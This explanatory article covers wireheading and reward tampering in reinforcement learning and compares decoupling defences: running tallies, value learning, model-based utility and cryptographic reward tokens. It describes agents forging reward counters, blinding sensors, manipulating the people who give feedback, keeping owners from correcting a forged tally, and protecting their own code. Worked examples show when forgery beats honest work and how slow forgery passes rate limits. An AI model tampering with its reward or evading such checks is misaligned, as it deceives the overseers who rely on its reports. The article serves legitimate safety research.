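# Decoupling the reward signal from the true reward as a defence against wireheading

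## What a reward signal is, and what wireheading does to it

Reinforcement learning trains a machine, called an agent, by trial and error. As the agent acts, a program gives it a number, the reward signal, for how well things are going, and a learning algorithm changes its behaviour to increase that number. The agent receives only the number, not the purpose behind it. If it can reach whatever produces the number, it may raise the number without doing the task, which researchers call wireheading. One group of proposed defences, called decoupling, separates the reward signal from the true reward, so that the signal is a measure of success, or evidence of it, rather than success itself.

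The word "wireheading" comes from experiments on rats. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, described rats that would work for current delivered through a wire into the brain. Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, reports that a rat with a lever stimulated itself about once every five seconds, and that a rat starved for a day stopped where the current came on and never went on to the food. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compared the lever press to any action by which a learning agent raises its own observed reward.

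### Reinforcement learning in one room

For example, the designers of a cleaning robot might want a flat free of trash. At the start, three pieces lie on the living-room floor. The robot has a wide-angle camera that covers the whole room. At every time step, a program counts the pieces of trash in the picture and writes the negative of that number into a memory cell called the reward counter. The counter holds −3 when three pieces are visible and 0 when the floor is clean.

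The state is the whole situation at one moment, including the positions of the robot and each piece of trash, whether the lens is clean, and the program's code. An action is something the robot can do in one step, such as rolling forward or closing its gripper. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The reward is the number for a single step, and the return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. A value function V(s) gives the expected return from state s onwards if the agent follows a given policy. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, set this out in the usual way as a Markov decision process, with a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) giving the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state.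 The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

Suppose an episode lasts ten steps and the robot needs two steps to bin one piece. A cleaning policy then earns −3, −2, −2, −1, −1 and five zeros, for a return of −9. A robot that sits still earns −3 at every step, for a return of −30. These returns are the values of the starting state under the two policies, and a learning algorithm that compares them will favour cleaning.

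So far "reward" has meant two things that happen to agree. The true reward, R, is the quantity the designers want to be large, whether or not any device measures it correctly. In the flat example, R is minus the number of pieces of trash lying anywhere in the flat. The observed reward, R̂, also called the reward signal, is the number that reaches the agent or its training algorithm. In the example, R̂ is whatever number is in the counter. A state s is corrupt if R̂(s) differs from R(s).

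As long as all the trash is in view and nobody interferes, R̂ equals R in every state the robot visits, and nothing in its experience shows which of the two it is maximising. In a lecture at the University of Edinburgh, Abel and Herrmann (2025) cite the field's much-quoted "reward hypothesis", which holds that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of "a received scalar signal". Read literally, the word "received" suggests that the goal is to maximise R̂, the signal that reaches the agent.

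### The reward channel, link by link

The reward channel is the physical and computational path by which R̂ comes about and reaches the learner. In the robot it has five links: the room itself, the camera, the reward function (the program that turns a picture into a number), the counter that stores the number, and the learning update that reads it. A common form of that update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α [R̂ + V(s′) − V(s)],

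where s′ is the next state and α is a small step size. The estimate for s moves a little towards the reward just received plus the estimate for what comes next. R appears nowhere in the formula. An error at any earlier link passes into the estimates, and from there into behaviour, exactly as a correct number would.

Everitt and Hutter sort interference with this path into three kinds. One kind, input tampering, feeds false information to an intact reward function. If the robot sticks tape over its lens, the program correctly counts no trash in the black picture, and the counter shows 0. In Everitt and Hutter's example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, and it stops driving. They also point out that an agent that shares its sensor with the reward function has a reason not to blind it, because the agent needs the sensor to find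 its way around. If the designers move the reward camera to the ceiling and leave the robot its own, the robot can blind the reward camera and still navigate, so its incentive to tamper grows.

Reward function tampering changes the rule that turns information into a number. The robot flips a sign in the program, so that each piece of trash counts +1. The camera still works, but a littered floor now earns reward. In a hypothetical case from Everitt and Hutter, a program that administers a computer system finds that one variable in memory tracks its own reward almost perfectly. It raises the variable far beyond the normal range, then begins to encrypt the system with a secret key so that nothing can lower the value.

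A similar case involves the next link, the stored number. An agent can leave the rule alone and overwrite its output. *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a post on an online forum, reserves the word "wireheading" for this category and gives setting a reward register as its example. Most writers use the word for interference anywhere along the path. The broader sense is more convenient for comparing defences, because a design can protect one link and leave the next exposed.

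Feedback tampering can arise only where people help to make the reward function. Suppose the owner goes through the robot's photographs every evening and marks the trash, and the program adjusts its rule to fit. The robot could delete photographs that would count against it, or persuade the owner to label a heap of newspapers as a decoration. Everitt and Hutter mention both an agent that prevents the user from giving feedback and one that manipulates the user into giving the wrong feedback. Designers collect feedback continuously because a rule fixed in advance is likely to contain mistakes, but this also gives the agent a person to influence.

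This does not mean that every trained robot will use the tape. A robot that plans with an accurate model of its own wiring can work out that using the tape would increase its reward. One that learns by trial and error has to use the tape by chance before the update can reinforce that behaviour. Even then, as *Clarifying wireheading terminology* notes, the trained policy may end up pursuing something other than its reward function. Everitt and Hutter therefore make claims about incentives, meaning what would serve the agent's objective. They treat incentives as a guide to behaviour in the limit of growing capability, and acknowledge that real behaviour also depends on the training algorithm, the data and the random seed.

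### Tampering and gaming

An agent can also collect undeserved reward without touching the channel. The program in the flat counts trash only in the living room, because that is where the trash was. If the robot sweeps everything into the corridor, the camera still shows the living room accurately and the program still works as designed, but it was designed to count the wrong thing. Everitt and Hutter call this reward gaming. The agent exploits a mistake in the process that computes the reward, whereas a tampering agent modifies that process.

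The table shows the ten-step returns for each course of action, assuming that sweeping out a piece takes one step and that each interference takes effect within the first step.

| What the robot does | Return in R̂ | Return in R |
|---|---|---|
| Sits still | −30 | −30 |
| Bins the trash | −9 | −9 |
| Sweeps the trash into the corridor (gaming) | −3 | −30 |
| Tapes over the lens (input tampering) | 0 | −30 |
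| Changes the rule to +1 per piece (function tampering) | +30 | −30 |
| Writes 1,000 into the counter at every step | +10,000 | −30 |

Ranked by R̂ alone, honest work comes second from the bottom. R̂ has a limit in the gaming row, because sweeping can never earn more than a clean room would. The rows below it have no such limit, because the counter can be set to any number, but the true return is equally bad in all four.

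Some definitions deliberately ignore the cause. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, define reward hacking as what happens when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. The robot's counter fails that test because each of the last four rows scores higher than cleaning on R̂ and lower on R. The cause does matter for choosing a remedy, though, because a more careful rule about corridors would do nothing about the tape. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a subset of reward hacking and argues that ordinary reward hacking calls for a better-specified objective, while wireheading calls for a different architecture.

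The line between gaming and legitimate ingenuity is also blurred. DeepMind (2020) places an agent that flipped a Lego block, instead of doing what its designers intended, on the same spectrum as the famous 37th move by the Go program AlphaGo, which surprised human experts. Both solutions were unexpected, and DeepMind's researchers say they have no objective way to tell gaming from ingenuity.

### Where wireheading stops

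The border between tampering and gaming is no sharper. Stuart Armstrong's forum post *Defining AI wireheading* (2019) imagines an AI that controls the weather and is rewarded for increasing air pressure. The AI might rewrite its internal reward counter, alter the wire that feeds the counter, or threaten the people who decide what signal the wire carries. It might also seize the world's barometers and set them to read high, or build a small dome around each barometer and pump in air. Armstrong counts all of these as clear wireheading. The AI could instead fill the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, which would actually raise the pressure. That would be a disaster, but it no longer looks like wireheading.

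Armstrong's explanation depends on scale. An agent wireheads, on his definition, if instead of moving towards a goal it manipulates "some narrow measurement channel" intended to measure that goal, and the channel then stops measuring it. A barometer, or the air just around it, is tiny compared with the atmosphere, whereas the carbon dioxide plan changes the atmosphere itself. But narrowness is a matter of degree. If the domes grew until they merged into a single dome around the planet, a clear case of wireheading would gradually become a clear case of something else. One reader replied that no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes, so the unclear cases might never occur, but the definition would still be vague.

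Armstrong's other cases also require judgement. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to circle endlessly and hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the course. He doubts that this is wireheading, because hitting targets is a large part of the game. The same circling would look to him much more like control of a narrow channel if it took place inside a rich city-building game, where the score is supposed to reflect taxes, roads and much else.

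The stricter vocabulary has the same problem. Everitt and Hutter allow that an agent may change what its sensors pick up, for instance by turning its head. They call this input tampering only when the relation between the world and the sensor reading leaves its "intended range of variation", so someone still has to specify what was intended. A later revision of their paper describes input tampering as a kind of gaming, because the reward function itself remains intact when its inputs are corrupted. The border between tampering and gaming matters in practice when someone claims that a design prevents wireheading, because that claim means little unless they specify which link in the channel the design protects.

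### Three things "decoupling" can mean

The most obvious way to protect the reward signal is to encrypt the reward program or put the counter where the robot cannot reach it. Everitt and Hutter do not expect such barriers to hold as agents grow more capable, so they look for designs that give the agent no reason to break in. Decoupling is one such approach. The word covers three different changes, and people arguing about it can easily mean different ones.

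One change is that the channel sends a running tally of the true reward the robot has earned so far, instead of a reward for each step. During the cleaning episode, the tally would read −3, −5, −7, −8, −9 and then stay at −9. The tally describes reward the robot has already earned, and the designers intend the robot to care about that reward rather than the reading.

Another defence, value learning, changes the agent's goal. The agent tries to maximise R, which it cannot observe, and treats R̂ as evidence about R. The robot starts with a probability P(R) for each candidate true reward function and updates it on data D using Bayes' rule, P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) P(R), where P(D | R) is the probability of those data if R were the true reward. It then picks the actions with the highest expected R. A zero in the counter matters to this robot only as evidence that the flat is clean, and a zero that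 appears after tape covers the lens is very weak evidence of that.

The last approach changes where the feedback comes from. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward the robot receives depends on the situation its action has just created, including any tape it has put over the lens. Designers can instead collect feedback that does not depend on the action just taken. For example, the owner might judge a recorded scene, or a move that the robot considered but did not carry out. If the owner has already given a verdict on taping the lens, the robot cannot change that verdict by taping the lens later. Everitt and Hutter describe a related arrangement, query access, in which the agent can look up the reward of any state without going there, and note that this decouples the reward information from the current state.

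These changes can occur separately or together. A robot could receive a running total and still act only to increase it, or it could treat the total as one more piece of evidence about R.

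## Reporting a running total instead of a reward

Reporting a running total is the simplest form of decoupling because it changes only the message the reward channel carries. The method is appealing because a record of earnings is different from the earnings themselves. Adding a zero to the balance printed on a bank statement puts no money in the account, and by the same reasoning, an agent that overwrites its running total earns no reward by doing so.

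The forum post *Artificial intelligence wireheading* asks why a very intelligent agent would not simply increase its reward number itself. It predicts that such an agent would "brick" itself, so that it stopped responding to commands and lost interest in everything else. Another explainer, *What is wireheading*, notes that this could be harmless if the agent merely stopped, but that a powerful agent might also act to prevent people from undoing the change. The tally is one possible answer to the post's question. It would avoid both outcomes if increasing the number earned the agent nothing, which depends on what the agent is trying to maximize.

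The algebra and the worked examples about tallies, here and below, follow from the definitions of reward and return already given. They do not come from a published source.

### Turning the total back into rewards

Let rₜ be the true reward at step t, and let C₀ be the tally at the start. An accurate channel reports C₁ = C₀ + r₁ after the first step, C₂ = C₀ + r₁ + r₂ after the second, and so on. A standard learning algorithm needs a reward for each step, so the designers have to convert the tally back into rewards. The natural way is to reward the agent with the rise in the tally since the last reading. If the tally is accurate, the rise at step t is exactly rₜ, and the agent learns what it would have learned from an ordinary reward signal.

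Over an episode of T steps, the payments add up to

(C₁ − C₀) + (C₂ − C₁) + … + (C_T − C_{T−1}) = C_T − C₀.

The sum telescopes, because every reading except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so cancels. The agent cannot change the first reading, so an agent that maximises its return will try to make the last one as large as possible, either by doing the task or by forging the reading.

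Many algorithms also discount later rewards, multiplying the reward at each step by a further factor γ slightly below 1. The sum then collapses less neatly, to

γ^{T−1}C_T − C₀ + (1 − γ)(C₁ + γC₂ + … + γ^{T−2}C_{T−1}).

Every reading after C₀ now has a positive weight, so the agent gains by inflating any of them. If a forgery lasts, the agent gains more by starting it earlier.

### Ten steps and one overwrite

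Suppose honest work earns one unit of true reward at each of ten steps. The tally is kept in a register that starts at 0 and can hold up to 1,000. At step 3, the agent can skip its work and instead overwrite the register with any number up to 1,000. It works normally at the other nine steps, but work adds nothing to the register once it is full. The table shows the result for three goals.

| What the agent maximises | Honest work | Overwriting at step 3 |
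|---|---|---|
| The final tally | 10 | 1,000 |
| The sum of the ten reported tallies | 55 | 8,003 |
| True reward | 10 | 9 |

In the first row, the designers reward increases in the tally, and forging earns a hundred times as much as working. Under an ordinary reward signal, a single forged reward of 1,000 plus nine honest units would have come to 1,009, so the new encoding removes almost none of the incentive to forge. The 9 units of true reward in the last row are also a generous estimate for the forging agent. Once the register is full, an agent that cares only about the final tally has no reason to keep working and could stop with 2 units.

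In the second row, the designers feed the tally into the learning algorithm as if it were a reward. An honest agent's readings run from 1 to 10 and add up to 55. The forger's readings are 1, 2 and then eight readings of 1,000. This version makes early forgery especially attractive, since overwriting the register at step 1 would bring 10,000. It also gives too much weight to early work. A unit earned at step 1 counts ten times because it appears in all ten readings, while a unit earned at step 10 counts once, so an honest agent would choose one unit at the first step over nine at the last.

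The agent does better by working honestly only in the third row, where overwriting means giving up a unit of something it wants and getting nothing in return. However, the tally does not create that preference. The designers have to build an agent whose goal is true reward, and such an agent would have no reason to forge an ordinary reward signal either.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) describes such an agent, a chess machine whose utility function (the formula by which it ranks outcomes) is the total number of games it will win in future. The machine keeps a counter of its wins in memory. When it considers raising the counter directly, it predicts that a version of itself with that habit would spend its time incrementing the counter and win fewer games, so it rejects the change and works to prevent it. The argument assumes that the machine's internal model represents "games of chess"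 and "winning" correctly. If the model treats the counter as the win, the same reasoning would lead the machine to forge the count. From 2011 onwards, researchers developed designs with true reward as the goal.

### Catching a forged total

A running total does have the advantage that brief faults correct themselves. If the message at step 4 is lost, the reading at step 5 still includes the missing unit. If the display fails at step 4 and the readings run 3, 500, 5, the agent receives +497 and then −495, which add up to the correct 2 units. An agent that can forge the message but not the stored count therefore has to keep forging until the end of the episode to keep the gain. Discounting weakens this protection. With γ = 0.9, the agent still gains about 36 units from the one-step forgery.

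Ignoring falls in the tally, on the grounds that an agent cannot un-earn a reward, would be a mistake if the agent can write to the register. The agent could set the register to 1,000, return it to 0 and set it to 1,000 again, receiving a reward for every rise. If it started at step 3 and alternated until step 10, it would receive a total of 4,000.

A limit on how fast the tally can rise is more useful. If true reward never exceeds 1 per step, a jump from 2 to 1,000 shows that something has gone wrong. A program that rejects any rise of more than 1 per step caps the forger's return at 10. It must compare each reading with the previous one, because if it only compared the tally with the number of steps elapsed, an agent with 3 units after seven steps could jump to 8 at the eighth.

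An agent that does no work and adds 1 to the register at every step stays within the limit. Its readings match those of an honest agent that earns one unit per step, although its true reward is 0. The incentive to forge depends on how reliably work produces reward. An agent that is certain to earn one unit per step gains nothing by forging, but over ten steps an agent that succeeds 80% of the time can expect 8 units from work and 10 from forgery.

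An independent count can expose an agent that forges its total slowly. The owner of a flat could weigh the trash that a cleaning robot has collected, and reward the robot according to the lower of that total and the robot's own. In the ten-step example, an agent that overwrites only its own register would receive 9, so it would earn more by working. If the agent can reach both counts, and each overwrite takes one step, it can forge both and receive 1,000. More counts would make the forgery take longer, but forging would still earn more than working as long as the agent could reach them all in time. Work from 2017 examines when a majority of sources can outvote the corrupt ones.

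The limit and the independent count work better together. Suppose the owner checks only some episodes, chosen at random, and gives no reward if the totals differ. An honest agent expects 8 units. Without the limit, a forger can claim 1,000, and the owner must check more than 99.2% of episodes to ensure that forgery brings less reward than honesty on average. With the limit, a forger can claim at most 10, and the owner needs to check only slightly more than 20%.

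The owner can correct a forged tally at any time until the end, whereas nobody can take back rewards that an agent has already received through an ordinary reward signal. If the owner discovers the forgery after step 9 and restores the true figure, the reading drops from 1,000 to 8, and an agent rewarded by changes in the tally loses 992 in one step. This gives the agent a reason to keep the owner away from the register. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, a survey of remedies for wireheading, warns that attempts to reduce a system's accumulated points may provoke a dangerous defensive reaction.

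### Eurisko, a program that edited its own credit

Eurisko, a program from the late 1970s, gives a real example of forged credit. Douglas Lenat designed it to change its own rules and goals as it looked for interesting discoveries in many fields. The program stored each concept as a set of labelled slots. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*, one slot, Worth, held a rating of up to 1,000. When Eurisko designed fleets for the war game Traveller, the rating of one weapon, the Energy Gun, began at 500 and eventually fell to 100. Another slot, My Creator, recorded where a concept came from. At first every such slot contained Lenat's name, but over time more and more of them named Eurisko's own rules.

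Eurisko also rated its rules by how often they contributed to a good result. According to Yampolskiy, one rule did nothing but find highly rated rules and add itself to the list of rules that had proposed them. This "parasite" rule reached a rating of 999. The discoveries were genuine, but the rule had not helped produce them. A limit on the size of each increase would probably have missed it, because the rule collected ordinary amounts of credit for other rules' successes. A separate log of which rule had run before each discovery would have exposed it, as long as the rules could not edit the log.

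Eurisko also changed the standard by which it judged itself. Lenat would leave the program running overnight and often find it inactive in the morning. Once, it had modified its rules so that making no errors counted as much as making productive discoveries, and had then satisfied the new rule by doing nothing. This is reward function tampering, whereas the parasite rule left the standard unchanged and falsified the record that Eurisko judged.

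Eurisko's rules had access to all of its code, including any safeguard Lenat might have added in the usual way. He eventually put the evaluating code in a small protected area that the rest of the program could not modify. This works for a program that can interfere with its evaluation only by editing code. A robot with the same protection could still interfere by covering the camera.

### Hidden, encrypted and resetting reward functions

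Yampolskiy groups Lenat's solution with other ways of making a reward function inaccessible, such as hiding it, encrypting it or wiring it into the hardware. He compares them to biology, where people and other animals cannot ordinarily rewrite their own DNA or neurons. He expects inaccessible functions to work for early systems with less than human ability, but gives several reasons why they might backfire in systems far beyond human ability. A system without access to its own reward function may be less capable than an unrestricted one. It may break the security or get a third party to do so, and if it realises that its designers have limited its access, it may try to influence them. These are predictions about hypothetical systems, but locking the code would not stop a system from trying to act through a third party or its designers.

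Cryptographic protection of a tally can be narrow. Suppose the counting program signs every reading with a secret key, so that the agent cannot forge one. A valid signature still doesn't guarantee that the flat is clean. If the cleaning robot tapes over its lens in the first step, the program signs a tally of 0, which still beats the −9 for cleaning.

Another proposal in Yampolskiy's survey lets the agent change its reward function but restores the original after a short time or a fixed number of steps. Yampolskiy considers this highly problematic because the agent could make one temporary change after another and end up in the same undesirable state. Resetting the tally instead of the function has a similar weakness. An agent that cares about the final reading could work honestly for nine steps, then overwrite the register at step 10, after the last reset. A reset helps here only if it happens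 after the agent's last chance to overwrite the register.

The size of the register also matters. Yampolskiy describes a reward-seeking machine that turns the matter of the universe into memory so that it can store an ever larger number for its total utility. The ceiling of 1,000 in the ten-step example would not restrain such a machine for long. A register with 10 binary digits can hold totals up to 1,023, and every extra digit roughly doubles the maximum. If only the hardware limits the total, the agent therefore has a reason to add memory. If the goal itself ignores any total above 1,000, more memory is useless to the agent, although it still has a reason to fill the memory it has.

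Some of the remedies rely on other machines. A network of connected minds might detect and correct a member that starts to wirehead. Competition might also eliminate machines that wirehead, since they would stop improving while their rivals continued. Yampolskiy expects this pressure to apply to systems up to roughly human level, but thinks a superintelligent system is more likely to end up with no competitors.

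Yampolskiy also questions Omohundro's reassurance about the chess machine. An agent can reject harmful changes to itself only if it predicts their effects correctly, and perfect prediction is impossible in practice. If its predictions were 99% accurate, Yampolskiy argues, one in every hundred decisions about self-modification would be wrong, and a machine that made trillions of decisions per second would go wrong as soon as someone turned it on. This exaggerates the danger, because it assumes that every decision is about self-modification, and a cautious agent could refuse to consider most such changes. But even an agent that wants to win real games of chess can damage its own goal by mistake.

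### Tokens that the agent cannot counterfeit

A tally is easy to forge because every number that fits in the register is a valid reading. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a reward without this weakness in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to John Danaher's summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the agent's ultimate goal would be to receive "cryptographic reward tokens", which are sequences of numbers that serve as keys to ciphers. The designers would generate the tokens before building the agent, store them securely and destroy them if the agent tried to seize them. As long as the agent cooperated, the designers would hand out tokens at a steady rate.

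In this scheme, unlike the tally, the signal is also the goal. The agent wants the token, and the designers rely on its inability to make one. Bostrom acknowledges that the agent could rewire itself to believe it had received a token, but argues that it would have no reason to do so if its goal were the token and not the belief. The same assumption about the agent's goal made honest work win in the third row of the table. He also warns that a superintelligent system might break the cipher, for instance by recovering traces of the random numbers the designers used.

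Bostrom adds a utility function with an upper limit. The first token gives the agent 99% of the greatest utility it can have, the second gives it 99% of what remains, and so on. Suppose that cooperation carries less than a 1% risk of losing the next token, that defection carries at least a 2% risk, and that losing that token also ends the supply. Cooperation is then worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 of the maximum from the next token alone, while defection is worth at most 0.98, even if the agent gets everything it wants afterwards. The margin in favour of cooperation can be as small as one ten-thousandth of the maximum.

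With so little room for error, the reliability of the people holding the tokens matters. According to Danaher, one of Bostrom's doubts is that the agent might distrust its human operators, or fear that they could become incapacitated or lose control to someone else. If these worries raised the perceived risk of cooperating from 1% to 3%, the calculation could favour defection. Bostrom also doubts that people could always tell whether the agent's work had been good for them, which, like the agent's distrust, could be a problem even if no tokens were forged.

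*Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the same chapter, treats the two parts of the scheme as separate options. Cryptographic rewards are meant to prevent wireheading, while heavy discounting makes long-term plans not worth the short-term risk of detection. The second option can work without cryptography. A later post, *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, proposes that developers satisfy an AI's unintended preferences when doing so takes few resources, as long as nobody catches the AI behaving dangerously. Its leading candidate for such a preference is a form of reward-seeking. The post adds that the arrangement must not make the AI less useful or substantially risk giving it more ambitious harmful goals.

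In the ten-step example, the owner could offer to write 1,000 into the register after any episode in which an independent count showed ten units of real work. An agent that cared only about its final tally could then get as much by working as by forging, and working would avoid the risk of discovery. The offer would fail if the agent could also forge the independent count.

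## Agents that value the world and read the signal as evidence, 2011 to 2016

Overwriting a tally is pointless only for an agent whose goal is the true reward itself. Between 2011 and 2016, a few researchers tried to define such an agent mathematically. They wrote about ideal agents with unlimited computing power, often starting from Marcus Hutter's AIXI. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, gives more weight to shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody could build AIXI, because it is uncomputable. But if even an ideal reward maximiser would tamper with its reward signal, making real agents more competent will not remove the problem.

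### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau described the delusion box, an imagined programmable device between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action for the world and a program d for the box. The world returns an observation oᵉ, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives o = d(oᵉ). The initial program leaves observations unchanged. The box stands for any control an agent has over its own inputs, such as the cleaning robot's tape.

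Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would use the box. A standard reinforcement learner receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it can program the box to replace every reward with 1. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box's existence, and r̄ the average reward it expects from honest behaviour if the box exists. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), even if a world without a box would always pay the maximum. The agent will therefore use the box once

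p > 1 / (2 − r̄).

If honest work earns an average reward of 0.5, the agent must be about 67% sure that the box exists before it switches, and about 91% sure if the average is 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to reach the required certainty, so a higher reward for honest work only delays the switch.

A goal-seeking agent also uses the box. It earns utility once, when its observations show that it has reached a fixed goal, and earns more for reaching the goal sooner, so it programs the box to display the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. A prediction-seeking agent, which earns utility by correctly predicting its next observation, has the box produce something easy to predict. Only a knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because it looks for observations that rule out as many theories of its environment as possible, and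 the output of its own program would reveal little about the world outside. Ring and Orseau argue for these results but do not claim to have fully proved them.

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to give up their true observations to benefit from the box, whereas the reinforcement learner needs to falsify only its reward and can still observe the environment and plan. Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, where the only alternative program sets the box's output to 0 forever, the best reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to preserve its own code. After tampering, such an agent would still act to protect its code if anything threatened it.

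According to *Delusion Box*, an entry on a forum wiki, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents in this family, included a case in which taking over the signal earns clearly more reward than following the rules.

### Dewey's two agents

At the same 2011 conference, Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that reinforcement learning produces agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this goal does not match human goals. He proposed replacing the reward with a utility function. Let h be a complete history, from the agent's first action to its last observation. A utility-maximising agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

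Σ_h P(h | past, a) U(h),

where P(h | past, a) is the probability of each complete history, given what has happened so far and the action under consideration. The ordinary reward maximiser is the special case in which U(h) adds up the rewards in the history. The designers can choose another U. Because a history includes the agent's actions as well as its observations, U can give a low score to any history in which the robot tapes over its lens. However, the designers would have to think of the tape in advance, along with every other trick.

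For cases where nobody can write down U, Dewey defined the value learner, which weights each candidate utility function by its probability after the whole history:

Σ_h P(h | past, a) Σ_U P(U | h) U(h).

The designers supply P(U | h), which determines what counts as evidence about the right utility function. A cleaning robot might begin unsure whether its owner wants the newspapers thrown out, and a history in which the owner shouts at it would lower the probability that the owner does.

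*Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post about Dewey's proposal, uses the example of a drone delivering a sandwich. It argues that the drone has to judge its actions by the utility function it will have afterwards, which those actions help to select. The post adds that this does not permit wireheading in the traditional sense, because the update is an abstract process, not a physical one. This is true of a number in memory, since overwriting the number does not change P(U | h), which is a mathematical rule. But the rule takes observations as its input, and if it treats a forged observation as good evidence, the agent can still benefit from forging one.

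### Utility computed from a model of the world

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, answered the delusion box by computing utility in two steps. The agent first uses its history to find the most probable model of its environment:

q₀ = argmax_q P(h | q) ρ(q).

Here q is a program that might describe the world, P(h | q) is the probability that it would produce the history, and ρ(q) is its prior probability, which is higher for shorter programs. The model has internal states that the agent cannot observe directly. If z is a possible history of those states, the agent's utility is

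u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q₀) u_{q₀}(h, z).

Suppose the cleaning robot's utility is 1 if the floor is clean and 0 otherwise. The sum is then the probability the robot's model gives to the floor being clean. The robot has seen three pieces of trash, so the probability is close to 0. If it tapes over the lens, its model predicts a black picture whether or not the trash is still there, so the probability barely changes.

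Hibbard arrived at this by thinking about his dogs. He could not see them, but he was confident they were resting in the kitchen, and he judged their happiness from his mental model of them. A film on television would deceive his senses, but he knew films were make-believe, so it would not change his beliefs about the dogs.

The designers must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. They can describe what matters, for instance with photographs of a person or a definition of income, and the agent then searches its model for something that fits the description. If nothing fits, the agent fails or has to keep searching. Hibbard also proposes a training period in which the agent concentrates on learning the model before it switches to the final utility function. He demonstrates the approach with two small examples and acknowledges that he has no proof for a broad class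 of agents. He does prove, under some common assumptions, that an agent able to rewrite its utility function will choose not to.

Hibbard's approach needs an accurate model, though he later argued that this is not a special weakness. An agent with a bad model will have much simpler problems than wireheading, he argued, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. He returned to the reward source in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, proposing that agents also learn models of how they calculate future values, to stop them from corrupting that source.

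Defining utility on the state of the world does not by itself prevent wireheading, because the agent's sensors are part of the world. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, construct a utility function that depends on the state but equals whatever number the corrupted sensor would report. An agent with this function would have the same incentive to tamper as an ordinary reward maximiser. To exclude such functions, they separate the condition of the reward sensor from the rest of the state, which they call the inner state. If utility depends only on the inner state, interfering with the sensor cannot raise it. If the sensor's condition can change utility by at most ε, the agent can gain at most ε by tampering.

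They also suggest a way to build utility functions that come close to this ideal. The function would score every small patch of the agent's description of the world by the same rule and add up the scores, so the patch containing the sensor would have little effect on the total. This works only if the description is laid out roughly like the world itself and the designers care about all parts of the world about equally. An office manager who cares about one building would not meet the second condition.

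### The temptation to choose one's lessons

Hibbard's agent has a fixed goal, but an agent that has to learn its goal can have an incentive to influence what it learns. This incentive is the core of what Abram Demski later called the hard problem of wireheading. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, illustrates it with an agent that considers it equally likely that its goal is to bake cakes or to kill people. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which goal is right before acting.

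A badly designed agent judges the results by its current, undecided values. If it asks, it expects to make one cake or three deaths with equal probability, and it counts each cake or death at half value, for a total of 0.25 × (1 + 3) = 1. If it does not ask, it causes three deaths and scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. Judging each outcome by the values that the answer would establish fixes this. The agent then asks, because asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

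The agent again has a reason not to ask if it can predict the answer. Suppose it knows that the programmer will say "cake". Asking now leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking still leads to three deaths, worth 1.5, so the agent avoids the question. If cakes were easier to produce than deaths, it would scheme to get someone to recommend cakes, and would give up some utility to do so.

Armstrong's solution is a principle he calls conservation of expected ethics. For each utility function u and each action a, the probability that the agent expects to assign to u after taking a must equal the probability it assigns to u now. The agent can still learn under this rule. For example, asking an honest question might move the probability of "cake" from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, but if both answers are equally likely, the expected probability is still 0.5. If the agent already knows what the answer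 will be, it must already have adopted the values it would learn from that answer.

Under this rule, the agent can still have a reason to avoid information. Suppose it can make either three of one product (the easy one) or one of the other (the hard one), and will find out which is which before it has to choose. Its expected score is 1.5. Someone then offers to tell it whether the right product is the easy one or the hard one, and it expects the answer "hard". Hearing this would lower its expected score to 1, so it avoids being told, even though the average probabilities of "cake" and "death" would both remain 0.5. Armstrong therefore strengthens the rule so that it applies given any fact the agent might learn. He does not know how to build an agent that satisfies the stronger rule, and concedes that the rule may be too strong to be useful.

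As an alternative, he describes an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. When its utility function switches from u to v, a correction adds the value it expected under u and subtracts the value it expects under v, so it neither gains nor loses from the switch. This removes the motive to interfere, but the agent would sacrifice any amount of what it will value later for a tiny gain now. It might also have no motive to maintain the mechanism that updates its values.

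### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter wanted to keep the reward signal because it lets people express satisfaction without writing a utility function. In their design, value reinforcement learning, the agent treats the signal as evidence about an unknown utility function. Their model covers a single decision. The agent takes an action a, and the world enters a state s. A person or program called the principal then scores the state with the true utility function u*. The score r = u*(s) is called the inner reward and serves as the true reward.

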